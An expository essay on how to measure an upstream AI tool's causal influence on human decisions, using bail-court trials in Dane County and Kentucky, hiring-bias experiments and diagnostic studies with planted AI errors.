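# Measuring how much an upstream AI step shaped a human's final decision

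## What influence means, and why agreement does not measure it

In many institutions, an AI system processes a case, such as an arrest, a loan application, or a chest scan, before a person makes the final decision. The person sees the system's output along with the rest of the file. An AI component in this position is an upstream AI step. Its influence on a decision is the difference between the decision the person made with the output and the one the same person would have made under a stated alternative, such as seeing no output.

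Upstream steps come in four kinds, which real systems often combine. Triage software sorts cases into queues, determining which cases a person looks at and how soon. Ranking software puts cases in order, which matters because a recruiter with time for twenty résumés will not reach the two-hundredth. Scoring or recommending software attaches a number or a suggested decision to a case that the person would have looked at anyway. Summarising software replaces part of the file with a summary, so the person may never learn a fact that was in the file.

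The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the AI output. Most institutions that log both can compute it in an afternoon, but it does not measure influence. A person and a piece of software can match because they looked at the same facts, and the log looks the same whether or not the output influenced the person.

### A bail court that withheld the tool half the time

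A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced unusually good data for telling influence apart from agreement. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner (called a "judge" in most published analyses) chooses between a signature bond and cash bail. A signature bond lets the arrestee leave without paying anything by signing a promise to return, while cash bail requires a deposit before release.

The upstream step is the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula. It turns nine facts about criminal history, plus the arrestee's age, into scores for the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula, which the county fitted to its own policies, turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The tool is very simple by current standards, but the same logic would apply to measuring a language model's influence.

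Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court staff calculated the assessment for every case, but the judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence as cases came in, so apart from the printout, the two groups of cases should differ only by chance. Because staff also calculated the assessment for odd-numbered cases, the records include recommendations for hundreds of hearings where the judge never saw them.

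*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. The counts below also appear in the slides of an earlier talk of the same title by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024).

| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
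| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

### Two potential decisions, one of them always missing

Each case has two potential decisions. D(1) is the decision the judge would make with the printout, and D(0) is the decision the judge would make without it. If cash bail counts as 1 and a signature bond as 0, the printout's influence in that case is D(1) − D(0). This equals +1 if the printout changed the decision from a signature bond to cash bail, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if the judge would have made the same decision either way.

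Nobody ever sees both. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing from May 2018 in which a man faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The tool recommended a signature bond with no conditions. Commissioner Brian Asmus called the case a "close call" and ordered what the tool recommended. Perhaps the printout tipped it. But close calls have to land somewhere, and this one might have landed on a signature bond anyway; D(0) for that hearing is not in any record because it never happened. (One can still ask how likely it is that the printout made the difference in such a case. That quantity is the probability of necessity, and it needs further assumptions.)

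A randomised trial does recover the average effect, the mean of D(1) − D(0) over all the cases. The estimate is the cash-bail rate with the printout minus the rate without it. The same subtraction works for any other yes-or-no feature of a decision, including whether it matched the tool.

### What 75.5% agreement is made of

An auditor usually has only the right-hand column of the table, because few institutions run their software and hide the result from the decision-maker. In that column, the judge matched the tool in 716 of 948 cases, or 75.5%. This match rate does not show that the tool influenced three-quarters of the county's bail decisions, though an auditor might well conclude that it did.

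With the printout withheld, the judge matched the tool in 659 of 943 cases, or 69.9%. The printout could not have influenced those decisions, so its effect on agreement is only the gap between this rate and the rate when the judge saw it, about 5.6 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues give that gap a standard error of 2.0 points (the typical error due to chance in which cases landed in which group), so the data are consistent with a true effect between a little under 2 points and a little under 10.

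Most of the 69.9% agreement arises because both the judge and the tool usually favour signature bonds. The judge chose them in 74.8% of the unaided cases and the tool recommended them in 63.5%. Two deciders who chose signature bonds at those rates but ignored the details of each case would still agree 56.7% of the time. The remaining 13 points reflect shared evidence. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard the great majority of the cases, said in an interview for the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), that the formula used mostly the same factors he cared about himself.

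Agreement can also understate influence. If a tool suggests bail of $10,000 and a judge who would have set $1,000 sets $5,000 instead, agreement is zero but the influence is $4,000.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that agreement with an AI does not show how its advice affected behaviour, and their review excludes studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. A common remedy is to look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that the person's final answer matches the AI's in those cases. They leave reliance undefined when the two answers already match because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can then tell whether the person relied on the AI or reached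 the same answer independently.

This repair needs a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI output, which Dane County does not have. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a way around that for experiments with separate groups. Take the share of unaided people who disagree with the AI, which is the room for movement, and divide the actual movement by it. In Dane County the unaided judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases and the printout moved agreement by 5.6 points, so the printout closed a bit less than a fifth of the gap. That is a more useful number than 75.5%, though it is a net figure, and a printout that sometimes pushed the judge *away* from the recommendation would drag it down. (*Beyond AI advice* computes the ratio case by case and sets negative values to zero, which discards exactly the evidence of such pushing away.)

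### An average effect near zero can hide real influence

Agreement rose, so the printout had some effect, but the judge set cash bail at nearly the same rate. The rate was 25.2% without the printout and 25.6% with it, a difference of 0.4 points with a standard error of 2.0. Imai and colleagues, working from the same cases in 2020, concluded that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, which is correct as a statement about that average.

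Splitting the cases by the tool's recommendation gives a different result. The split is fair because the recommendation depends only on facts that were fixed before anyone decided whether to print it.

| Cases | Cash bail, printout withheld | Cash bail, printout shown | Difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) | +8.3 | 3.8 |
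| Tool recommended signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) | −3.4 | 1.9 |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) | +0.4 | 2.0 |

These percentages are calculated from the published counts, with differences taken before rounding. For rates p₁ and p₀ in groups of n₁ and n₀ cases, the standard error of the difference is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀.

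The printout made the judge harsher where it recommended cash and more lenient where it recommended a signature bond. The tool recommended cash in about 36% of all the cases and a signature bond in the other 64%. Weighting the two shifts accordingly gives +3.0 and −2.2 points. For the overall cash-bail rate they nearly cancel, leaving 0.8. For agreement, both shifts count as movement toward the tool, so they add up to 5.2. (The raw differences are 0.4 and 5.6 because, by luck, slightly fewer of the aided cases drew a cash recommendation.)

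The shift toward cash is a little more than two standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16 points. The shift toward leniency is less than two standard errors from zero, so on these counts alone it could be noise. Greiner and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted hearings by score. With the printout, signature bonds were more common at a low new-crime score of 2 and less common at scores of 4, 5 and 6, and they suggest that the opposing effects "washed out" in the total. But that analysis covers the same first year of the trial, so it is hardly independent evidence. The summary of the final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides better support. It describes modest but statistically significant shifts toward the tool's recommendations. Among arrestees with a new-crime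 score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not.

Even the 5.2 points are a net figure. Based on the counts alone, the printout could have changed anywhere from about 5% of decisions to about half of them, with most of the changes offsetting one another at the upper end. The upper figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption, such as that the printout never pushed the judge away from its own recommendation. That assumption can't be checked directly in any trial where each case is shown to only one judge, once.

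Coding every decision as cash or signature also discards the bail amounts. In the interim data, average bail did not differ significantly between the groups, but the variance of the amounts was about half as large with the printout. If that result is real, the tool made bail more uniform without changing the average, which neither an agreement rate nor an average effect would show. The result deserves some suspicion because bail amounts went as high as $1,000,000, and the test Greiner and colleagues used to compare variances is sensitive to a few extreme values.

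### Influence compared with what?

All the figures so far compare the hearing with the printout to one alternative, or baseline, which is the same hearing without the printout. Influence can be measured only against a specified baseline, and "no AI" is less definite than it sounds.

The unaided judge still had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, statements from a prosecutor and a public defender, and a desktop computer with the state's court records. The 5.6 points measure what the printout added to this information. The printout might have had a much larger effect on a judge who had none of it.

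Greiner and colleagues report that the prosecutor and the defender received the printout as well as the judge, usually minutes before the hearings began, and that the commissioner often encouraged them to refer to it in their arguments. If a hearing was about to end without anyone mentioning the printout, a court employee frequently brought it up. So the trial measured the combined effect of all this, not of the recommendation alone. Hanson said that he looked first at the missed-court score and the arrestee's record of missed dates, and paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it rested on evidence. An agreement rate counts matches with the recommendation, but the printout's tidy criminal history may well have been what influenced him.

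Hanson's account of his own attention also needs some caution. He said that he paid little attention to the flag for violent crime, yet when an arrestee had that flag, signature bonds were notably less common with the printout than without it. The interim report suggests that flagged arrestees tend to have long records, which the printout displayed more clearly. That may be right, and it would be consistent with the criminal history, rather than the flag, influencing the decisions.

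The tool may also have influenced the unaided half of the trial. Hanson saw the printout in about half of his cases for two and a half years, and he said he became better at guessing what it would have shown when it was missing. If his guesses were any good, the tool was influencing decisions he made without it. D(0) would then have drifted toward D(1), and 5.6 points would understate the tool's influence relative to a court that had never used it. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that showing the printout in one case does not affect the decision in another (statisticians call such an effect interference). They restrict the data to first-arrest cases to make the assumption more believable, and they cite earlier evidence consistent with it. This addresses the risk that a judge remembers an arrestee's previous printout, but it does not obviously help if the judge has learned the formula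 from other cases.

Other baselines would answer other questions:

- **A different output.** Show a signature-bond recommendation where the formula produced cash bail, and leave everything else on the page alone. The difference isolates the recommendation.
- **The raw documents.** Hand the judge the court records that staff consulted, with no scores. The difference isolates the scoring from the work of gathering the facts.
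- **The same advice from a human.** Have an experienced court officer give the identical recommendation. The difference is whatever comes from its being a machine's.

We have no reason to expect these numbers to be close, and a claim that an AI system "influenced" 5% of decisions could be true on one baseline and badly wrong on another. Greiner and colleagues warn that using Dane County before 2017 as the baseline would make it hard to separate the tool's effect from the effects of other bail reforms, including faster first hearings, that the county introduced with it.

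### When two reasons would each have been enough

Comparing D(1) with D(0) has a well-known limitation, which is that it can miss the influence of a printout when another input would have led to the same decision. Suppose that a judge sets cash bail whenever the tool's printout recommends it, and also whenever the prosecutor reports a recent missed court date. If both happen in one case, removing either the printout or the report alone still leaves cash bail, so the comparison assigns each zero influence. But if both are removed, the judge releases the arrestee on a signature bond.

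This is overdetermination, where a decision has two or more causes, each sufficient without the others. Each zero is the correct measure of what would have changed if that one reason had been missing, but together the zeros do not explain why the arrestee is in jail. Explaining that requires a baseline that removes both reasons together, or a different definition of cause.

In a bail court, the same evidence probably often reaches the judge from several sources. The tool counts missed court dates, the prosecutor mentions them, and the judge can look them up. When the evidence is strong and every source provides it, removing any one source is unlikely to change the decision. The tool can therefore have a small average effect even if the judge reads every printout closely and weighs it in good faith.

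### Influence is not accuracy, and it is not blame

The printout moved decisions toward the tool, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. They counted it as an error to require cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or to release on a signature bond someone who would not. The tool's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash from more people who would not have gone on to commit a crime. These results come from one county and use interim data covering about 40% of the cases the trial enrolled.

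The final report supports the same conclusion. New criminal activity followed in 28% of the cases with the printout and 27% of those without, and missed court dates and days in jail did not differ significantly either. In 2019, Hanson had told an interviewer he would be "astonished" if the printout made no difference to outcomes like these. The research team offers what it calls guesses about the reasons. The tool may not have separated risky arrestees from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail itself may have deterred almost nobody. The team estimates that only about 5% of arrestees would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a large influence on the judge could have changed outcomes very little.

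How good a recommendation looks can change after its influence on the decision has ended. In the "close call" hearing, any influence the printout had on the commissioner was over by the end of the hearing in May. The recommendation looked right about two months later, when the man came back to court with no new crimes on his record, but wrong a little more than two months after that, when he broke his promise.

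Showing influence does not establish blame. A judge who changes a decision because of a sound and relevant printout has been influenced but has done nothing wrong. A vendor can be at fault for selling a careless formula even if the formula had no influence because every judge in the court would have ruled the same way without it. Courts that assign liability have their own tests for causation, but they also ask what each party owed to whom and whether it took reasonable care, which cannot be determined from the Dane County figures.

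## Experiments that show, withhold or falsify the AI output

The Dane County trial compared hearings with the printout to hearings without it. Researchers who work with volunteers and invented cases have more freedom than a court. They can plant a wrong answer in the AI output, or have people commit to an answer before seeing any output. Each design measures influence against a different baseline, so two careful experiments on the same tool can give quite different figures.

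### Withholding the output or planting an error

When people are randomly assigned to see the AI output or not, the difference between the groups is the average effect of seeing it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with professional radiologists, and also varied whether they got contextual information that the AI did not have. The context improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. This finding of underuse is a useful corrective to the literature on automation bias (the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even when it is wrong), which mostly focuses on excessive trust.

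Another design shows every participant an AI output and randomizes whether it is correct. Both groups use the same interface and know that an AI is involved, so any difference between them comes from the content of the output. This avoids the main problem with agreement rates, since shared evidence cannot explain why doctors name a particular wrong diagnosis far more often when an experimenter has planted it in the output. The design can't show whether people would have done better without AI, because every participant sees an AI output.

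Experimenters who use a language model also have to decide whether to show participants live or stored answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tried both. One study queried the model live, while the next showed stored answers from a real model so that everyone who asked for advice got a complete answer without delays or failed queries. Stored answers make the treatment more consistent, but participants can't ask follow-up questions that might expose a mistake or reinforce it.

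### Weight of advice

Neither design shows how far any one person moved. To see that, an experimenter can record a person's own answer, then show the output, then let the person revise. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this sequence for yes-or-no predictions, where a natural measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice:

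weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist kept the initial estimate, and 1 means that the pathologist adopted the AI's.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with this ratio. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, though the match may well have made the pathologist more confident. The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example, a final answer of 45% gives 1.25, and one of 10% gives −0.5. Researchers often clip such values to 1 and 0, which can hide how strongly people reacted. When the first answer is close to the advice, even a small change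 can produce an extreme value. With a first answer of 38% and advice of 40%, a final answer of 34% gives −2.

One replacement divides the size of the revision by the sum of that size and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. A pathologist who reacts to the AI's 40% by dropping from 20% to 0% scores one-third, the same as a colleague who moves a third of the way toward the AI. Another option is to fit a regression that predicts final answers from first answers and advice, and take the weight from the coefficients.

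The estimated influence of AI advice depends on the measure used. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weight on advice from the participant's personal AI was 0.55 when estimated by regression and 0.41 when measured by the weight-of-advice ratio, calculated after dropping small gaps and clipping.

Both measures also share a weakness, which is that they take the first answer as the baseline. That is the right baseline only if the person would have stuck to it on a second look. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour-cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's prediction. The AI's figure carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier estimate, and somewhat more under time pressure than without it. In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had originally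 been on the correct side of a clinical threshold ended up on the wrong side along with a mistaken AI. (The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including the many where the AI was right, so the rate among its mistakes must be higher.)

But nobody in the experiment did the task twice without AI, and people who estimate percentages by eye rarely give the same number two weeks apart, so some of the experts would have crossed the threshold anyway. The regression could also overstate the AI's influence, because an expert's second estimate and the AI's prediction both tend toward the true percentage. After a poor first estimate, the second would usually land nearer the AI's figure even if the screen had shown no prediction. Comparison with a control group that answers twice without any AI output would show how much of the movement was due to the AI.

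### Recording a first answer can change the final one

Asking people for an answer before they see the AI output can itself change their final decision. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the findings the AI had flagged from the start. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags, and could then revise it. The first group reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for the second.

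The radiologists who could revise their answers changed only 70 of 10,560, and switched in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. Forty-seven of the changes added a finding that the AI had flagged. That group had roughly 1,160 flagged findings to consider, so its provisional answers must already have included about 61% of them. Measured by revisions, the flags raised the reporting of flagged findings by about 4 percentage points. Comparing the provisional answers with those of the group that saw the flags from the start gives an increase of about 10 points. This larger estimate is uncertain because it compares two small groups of different people, although both groups used the same software and read the same X-rays.

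The likely reason is that people dislike reopening finished work and reversing themselves. If so, an answer-then-revise experiment will understate the influence of a tool whose output people see from the start at work. The design still suits workplaces where people must answer before seeing the output. The effect may not be universal, since Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own, with a similar setup and lay participants, in which they detected no anchoring (extra pull toward advice seen early).

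A conversational model's advice can also change if it receives the human's answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and others entered their own analysis before reading the AI's. In both groups, the system had instructions to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of the cases where the AI went first, but in 48% of those where the clinician did. Clinicians who went first and then agreed with the AI may therefore have been agreeing with their own diagnoses repeated back to them. An experimenter can prevent this by generating the AI's output before the model receives the clinician's answer.

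Clinicians who saw the AI's output before answering scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the output and 82% afterward. The 3-point difference between the two workflows could easily be due to chance. The averages also combine gains and losses. Among clinicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

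### Biased recommendations in hiring

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, planted bias rather than errors in the AI output. They recruited 575 people online and analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios from the 528 whose data they could use. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant), and the fifth candidate was an unqualified decoy. The researchers matched the qualified résumés for quality and signalled race through names and memberships of student or ethnic associations. Participants who avoided the decoy had to pick more candidates from one group than the other, because three picks can't be split evenly.

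The "AI" was a simulation whose racial preferences the researchers set. Each participant completed one scenario with no AI, one with neutral recommendations (one candidate from each group), one with moderate bias and one with severe bias. The moderate level was based on tests of real language models and favoured one group about three-quarters of the time. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

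| AI recommendations | Participants favouring White candidates, high-status jobs | Participants favouring White candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bias toward White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 9% | 14% |

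Wilson and colleagues' statistical model of the choices predicts that people follow the AI in about 85% to 90% of scenarios under severe bias. Under moderate bias, it predicts that their choices split in nearly the same proportions as the AI's recommendations.

Comparing these figures with no AI rather than neutral AI makes little difference for high-status jobs but matters for low-status ones. In those jobs, moderate bias toward White candidates had a statistically significant effect only compared with no AI, and moderate bias against them had one only compared with neutral AI. The neutral baseline is cleaner because the neutral scenario came in random order among the biased ones. The scenario without AI always came first, so comparisons with it mix the effect of the AI with the effect of practice.

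Three features of the study may have raised the 90% figure. The qualified candidates were so evenly matched that participants had little reason to overrule the AI. Anyone who accepted both recommendations of a severely biased AI had also already favoured its preferred group, whoever they picked third. Wilson and colleagues also dropped the 345 scenarios in which someone picked the decoy, which the AI never recommended. Some of those choices may have come from people who were paying the AI little attention, so removing them could make participants look more likely to follow it. Still, none of this would produce a swing from 9% to 90% by itself, so biased recommendations evidently can decide who gets the interview when candidates are close.

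After the task, participants rated the quality of the recommendations and how important they were to their decisions. People who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against them than when there was no AI. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias in line with racial stereotypes changed choices by only 4% on average, but severe bias contrary to stereotypes changed them by 49.3%. Perhaps people recognised the bias in the stereotyped lists and missed it in the others. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact numbers may not hold up, but the results are a good reason not to measure influence by asking people whether they felt influenced.

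### Sorting responses into types

An average does not distinguish a few people who always follow the AI from many who follow it sometimes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, classify responses by taking one manager and one applicant and listing three potential decisions: what the manager would do if the software recommended hiring, if it recommended against, and if it made no recommendation. With two possible decisions under each of three conditions, there are eight patterns, which they sort into four types:

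- **Ignore:** the decision is the same under all three conditions.
- **Comply:** the decision matches whatever the software recommends.
- **Defy:** the decision is the opposite of whatever the software recommends.
- **Change:** either recommendation makes the manager abandon the decision they would have made with none.

They then assume that a recommendation to hire never turns a hire into a rejection, and that a recommendation to reject never does the reverse. This assumption, called monotonicity, removes the defy and change types, and with them gone an experiment can estimate how common each remaining pattern is. Wilson and colleagues' results for high-status jobs will serve as an example, with the neutral recommendations standing in for "no recommendation":

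| If AI is severely biased against White candidates | If AI is neutral | If AI is severely biased toward White candidates | Type | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours White | Favours White | Favours White | Ignore | 9.3% |
| Favours others | Favours others | Favours others | Ignore | 9.6% |
| Favours others | Favours White | Favours White | Comply | 39.5% |
| Favours others | Favours others | Favours White | Comply | 41.6% |

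The top figure is the share who favoured White candidates even when the AI was severely biased against them. Subtracting it from the neutral rate gives 39.5%, subtracting the neutral rate from the rate under severe pro-White bias gives 41.6%, and the remainder is 9.6%. The two differences add up to about 81%, the share of scenarios in which the AI could have determined which group came out ahead. If some participants would have reacted against a biased list, monotonicity fails and the share of compliers is higher than 81%, because defiers offset some compliers in the averages.

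The types describe a person's response to a particular case, so the same manager may comply with the software on a borderline applicant but ignore it when the applicant is a former colleague. A manager who accepts every warning but no endorsement will comply on applicants they would otherwise have hired and ignore the software on those they would otherwise have rejected. No experiment can classify an individual decision with certainty, because the manager decides about each applicant under only one condition.

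McLaughlin and Spiess add that the potential decisions depend on how the software treats everyone else. A recommendation to hire is much more informative if the software recommends one applicant in fifty than if it recommends everybody. The absence of a recommendation can also be informative. If a manager knows that the software flags weak applicants, an applicant without a flag looks better than they would if the company had no software. Having no recommendation in a particular case is therefore a different baseline from having no AI at all.

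### Wrong diagnoses, and the missing comparison group

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether doctors with training in AI resist its bad advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

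Graders who did not know each physician's group gave an average score of 84.9% to physicians with error-free recommendations and 73.3% to those with flawed ones. The raw gap is 11.6 points. The preprint's headline figure of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) is statistically adjusted. Physicians with error-free recommendations also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often (90.5% versus 76.1%).

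Averaging over all six cases dilutes the effect of the errors, because both groups received sound recommendations on three of the cases. If the planted errors did no harm outside their own cases, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors could hurt only physicians who consulted it, the gap among those physicians on the flawed cases would be around 40 points (28 divided by 0.7). This estimate is rough, but it shows that reading a bad recommendation can have a much larger effect than having one available.

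One objection to calling this automation bias is that wrong information from any source, such as a trusted colleague, might have had the same effect. The trial cannot rule this out because all its planted errors were presented under an AI's name. Testing it would require another group of physicians who got the same flawed recommendations under a human colleague's name, and ideally a group who got the error-free ones under that name too. If errors reduced performance by 14 points under both labels, automation would add nothing to the effect. If the drop were 14 points under the AI label but only 6 under the human one, the other 8 would be due to the source being a machine.

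Evidence from other tasks gives the objection some support. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants gave advice from a human expert and a personal AI the same weight, 0.55, but gave advice from an AI system provided by their company a weight of 0.65. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) found that people changed their answers more often for an AI on questions about art, cities and census data, but more often for a human when detecting sarcasm. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much. These results make it doubtful that people follow AI advice in a way that they don't follow human advice.

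However, the objection matters little to a hospital that wants to know whether its software misled its doctors, because the recommendations influenced the diagnoses whether or not a colleague's would have done the same. The lack of a group with no AI would matter more. If unaided physicians would have scored 84% on these cases, the flawed recommendations caused nearly all of the gap. If they would have scored 74%, the good recommendations caused most of it, and the flawed ones did hardly any net harm.

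Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw a note about ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who had only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

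Since every physician could see the recommendations, the 7.6 points measure the influence of the warnings, not of ChatGPT. The earlier trial used different physicians, a different model and a different comparison, so we can't conclude that the warnings undid about half of the 14-point damage found there. The traffic light was also a second upstream AI step, because the researchers calculated it from the ratings of three other language models. Some physicians may have scrutinised the recommendation more closely, while others may simply have obeyed the light. A group whose lights were sometimes wrong would help to distinguish these responses.

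### What changes outside the experiment

In experiments that use written cases, participants know only what is on the page. A hiring manager who has met the applicant, or a doctor who has examined the patient, knows things the software does not, and so has better reasons to overrule it. These experiments therefore probably overstate how often people follow AI at work. But real work is often more hurried, and Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathologists in their study relied on the AI more when they had less time.

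A volunteer's mistake on a written case harms no patient, so experiments usually pay for accuracy as a substitute for real stakes. Payment does not eliminate the AI's influence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that effect even when the advice was wrong and correct answers earned money. The influence may still depend on the stakes, however. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, seeing the flags from the start raised the reporting of flagged non-critical findings from 65% to 76%, but that of critical findings only from 65% to 67%. This evidence is tentative because they made the comparison after seeing their results.

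Another problem is that an experimenter with only six cases per physician has to plant errors often to have enough to study. Suppose a wrong recommendation lowers performance on that case by 28 points, as in the rough calculation from Qazi and colleagues' trial, and a hospital's software is wrong in 5% of cases. The average loss over all cases would then be 1.4 points. That estimate assumes people respond to rare errors as they do to common ones. Physicians may check a recommendation closely after just catching two mistakes but not check at all after a month of good advice, so each error could do more harm in the hospital than in the experiment.

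Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, build this sort of dependence into a model of a judge. They define responsiveness as the probability that the judge follows the tool when it disagrees with the decision the judge would have made without it. In one version, responsiveness is b + a × s, where s is the share of the judge's earlier cases that included the tool's output, b is responsiveness with no such exposure, and a is how strongly exposure affects responsiveness.

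Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.4, and following the tool in every case would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points. In a trial that shows the output in half of all cases, responsiveness settles at 0.4 and the measured effect is 4 points. If the court then adopts the tool for every case, responsiveness rises to 0.6 and the effect to 6 points. Even with proper randomisation, the trial's estimate is a third lower than the effect of the policy the court was considering.

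A trial can also overstate the effect. In Raji and Liu's second version, the judge responds less as high-risk warnings accumulate, so a trial that shows only half of them overstates the effect of showing them all. In a third, the judge's trust falls after visible mistakes. When they applied such rules to the Dane County records in simulations, changing how the output was distributed among the simulated judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because Raji and Liu chose how the judges behaved, the simulations show how large the error could be but don't establish that the Dane County trial was wrong. They also point out that the Dane County researchers' test for spillover between cases would probably miss the problem, because it reshuffled the order of cases without changing the share that had a printout.

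They suggest randomising decision-makers as well as cases, so that some people always see the output and others never do. This is closer to the choice an institution faces, but it needs many decision-makers. With only one judge in each group, a study could not separate the tool's effect from the difference between the judges.

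## Estimating influence from natural experiments and decision logs

Few institutions will withhold their software's output at random, as Dane County did. An auditor usually has to look later for a comparison that was not planned as an experiment, such as a law that introduced recommendations for some cases but not others, or a score cut-off that separates nearly identical cases. Without one, the auditor has only the logs of what the software recommended and what people did.

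### A Kentucky law that covered only some cases

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky. Within 24 hours of a booking, a court employee phoned a judge, described the case, and got a decision within a few minutes. The employee had filled in a checklist of twelve questions, mostly about criminal history, which produced a score from 0 to 24. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the score.

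In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail ("lenient bail") for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

The Dane County printout combined scores with a recommendation. In Kentucky the scores came before the recommendation, so the baseline there can be a judge who has the prediction but no recommendation.

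Albright first uses a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the lenient-bail rate among high-risk cases from the change among low- and moderate-risk cases. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Using about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, Albright found that the lenient-bail rate rose by 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about half.

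The method assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the law. They did so before it, but Albright had less than three months of earlier data because Kentucky had changed the checklist in March, and could have missed a slow drift. The assumption also fails if something else changes for one group at the same time. Under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have changed who came before the judges, so Albright dropped those offences.

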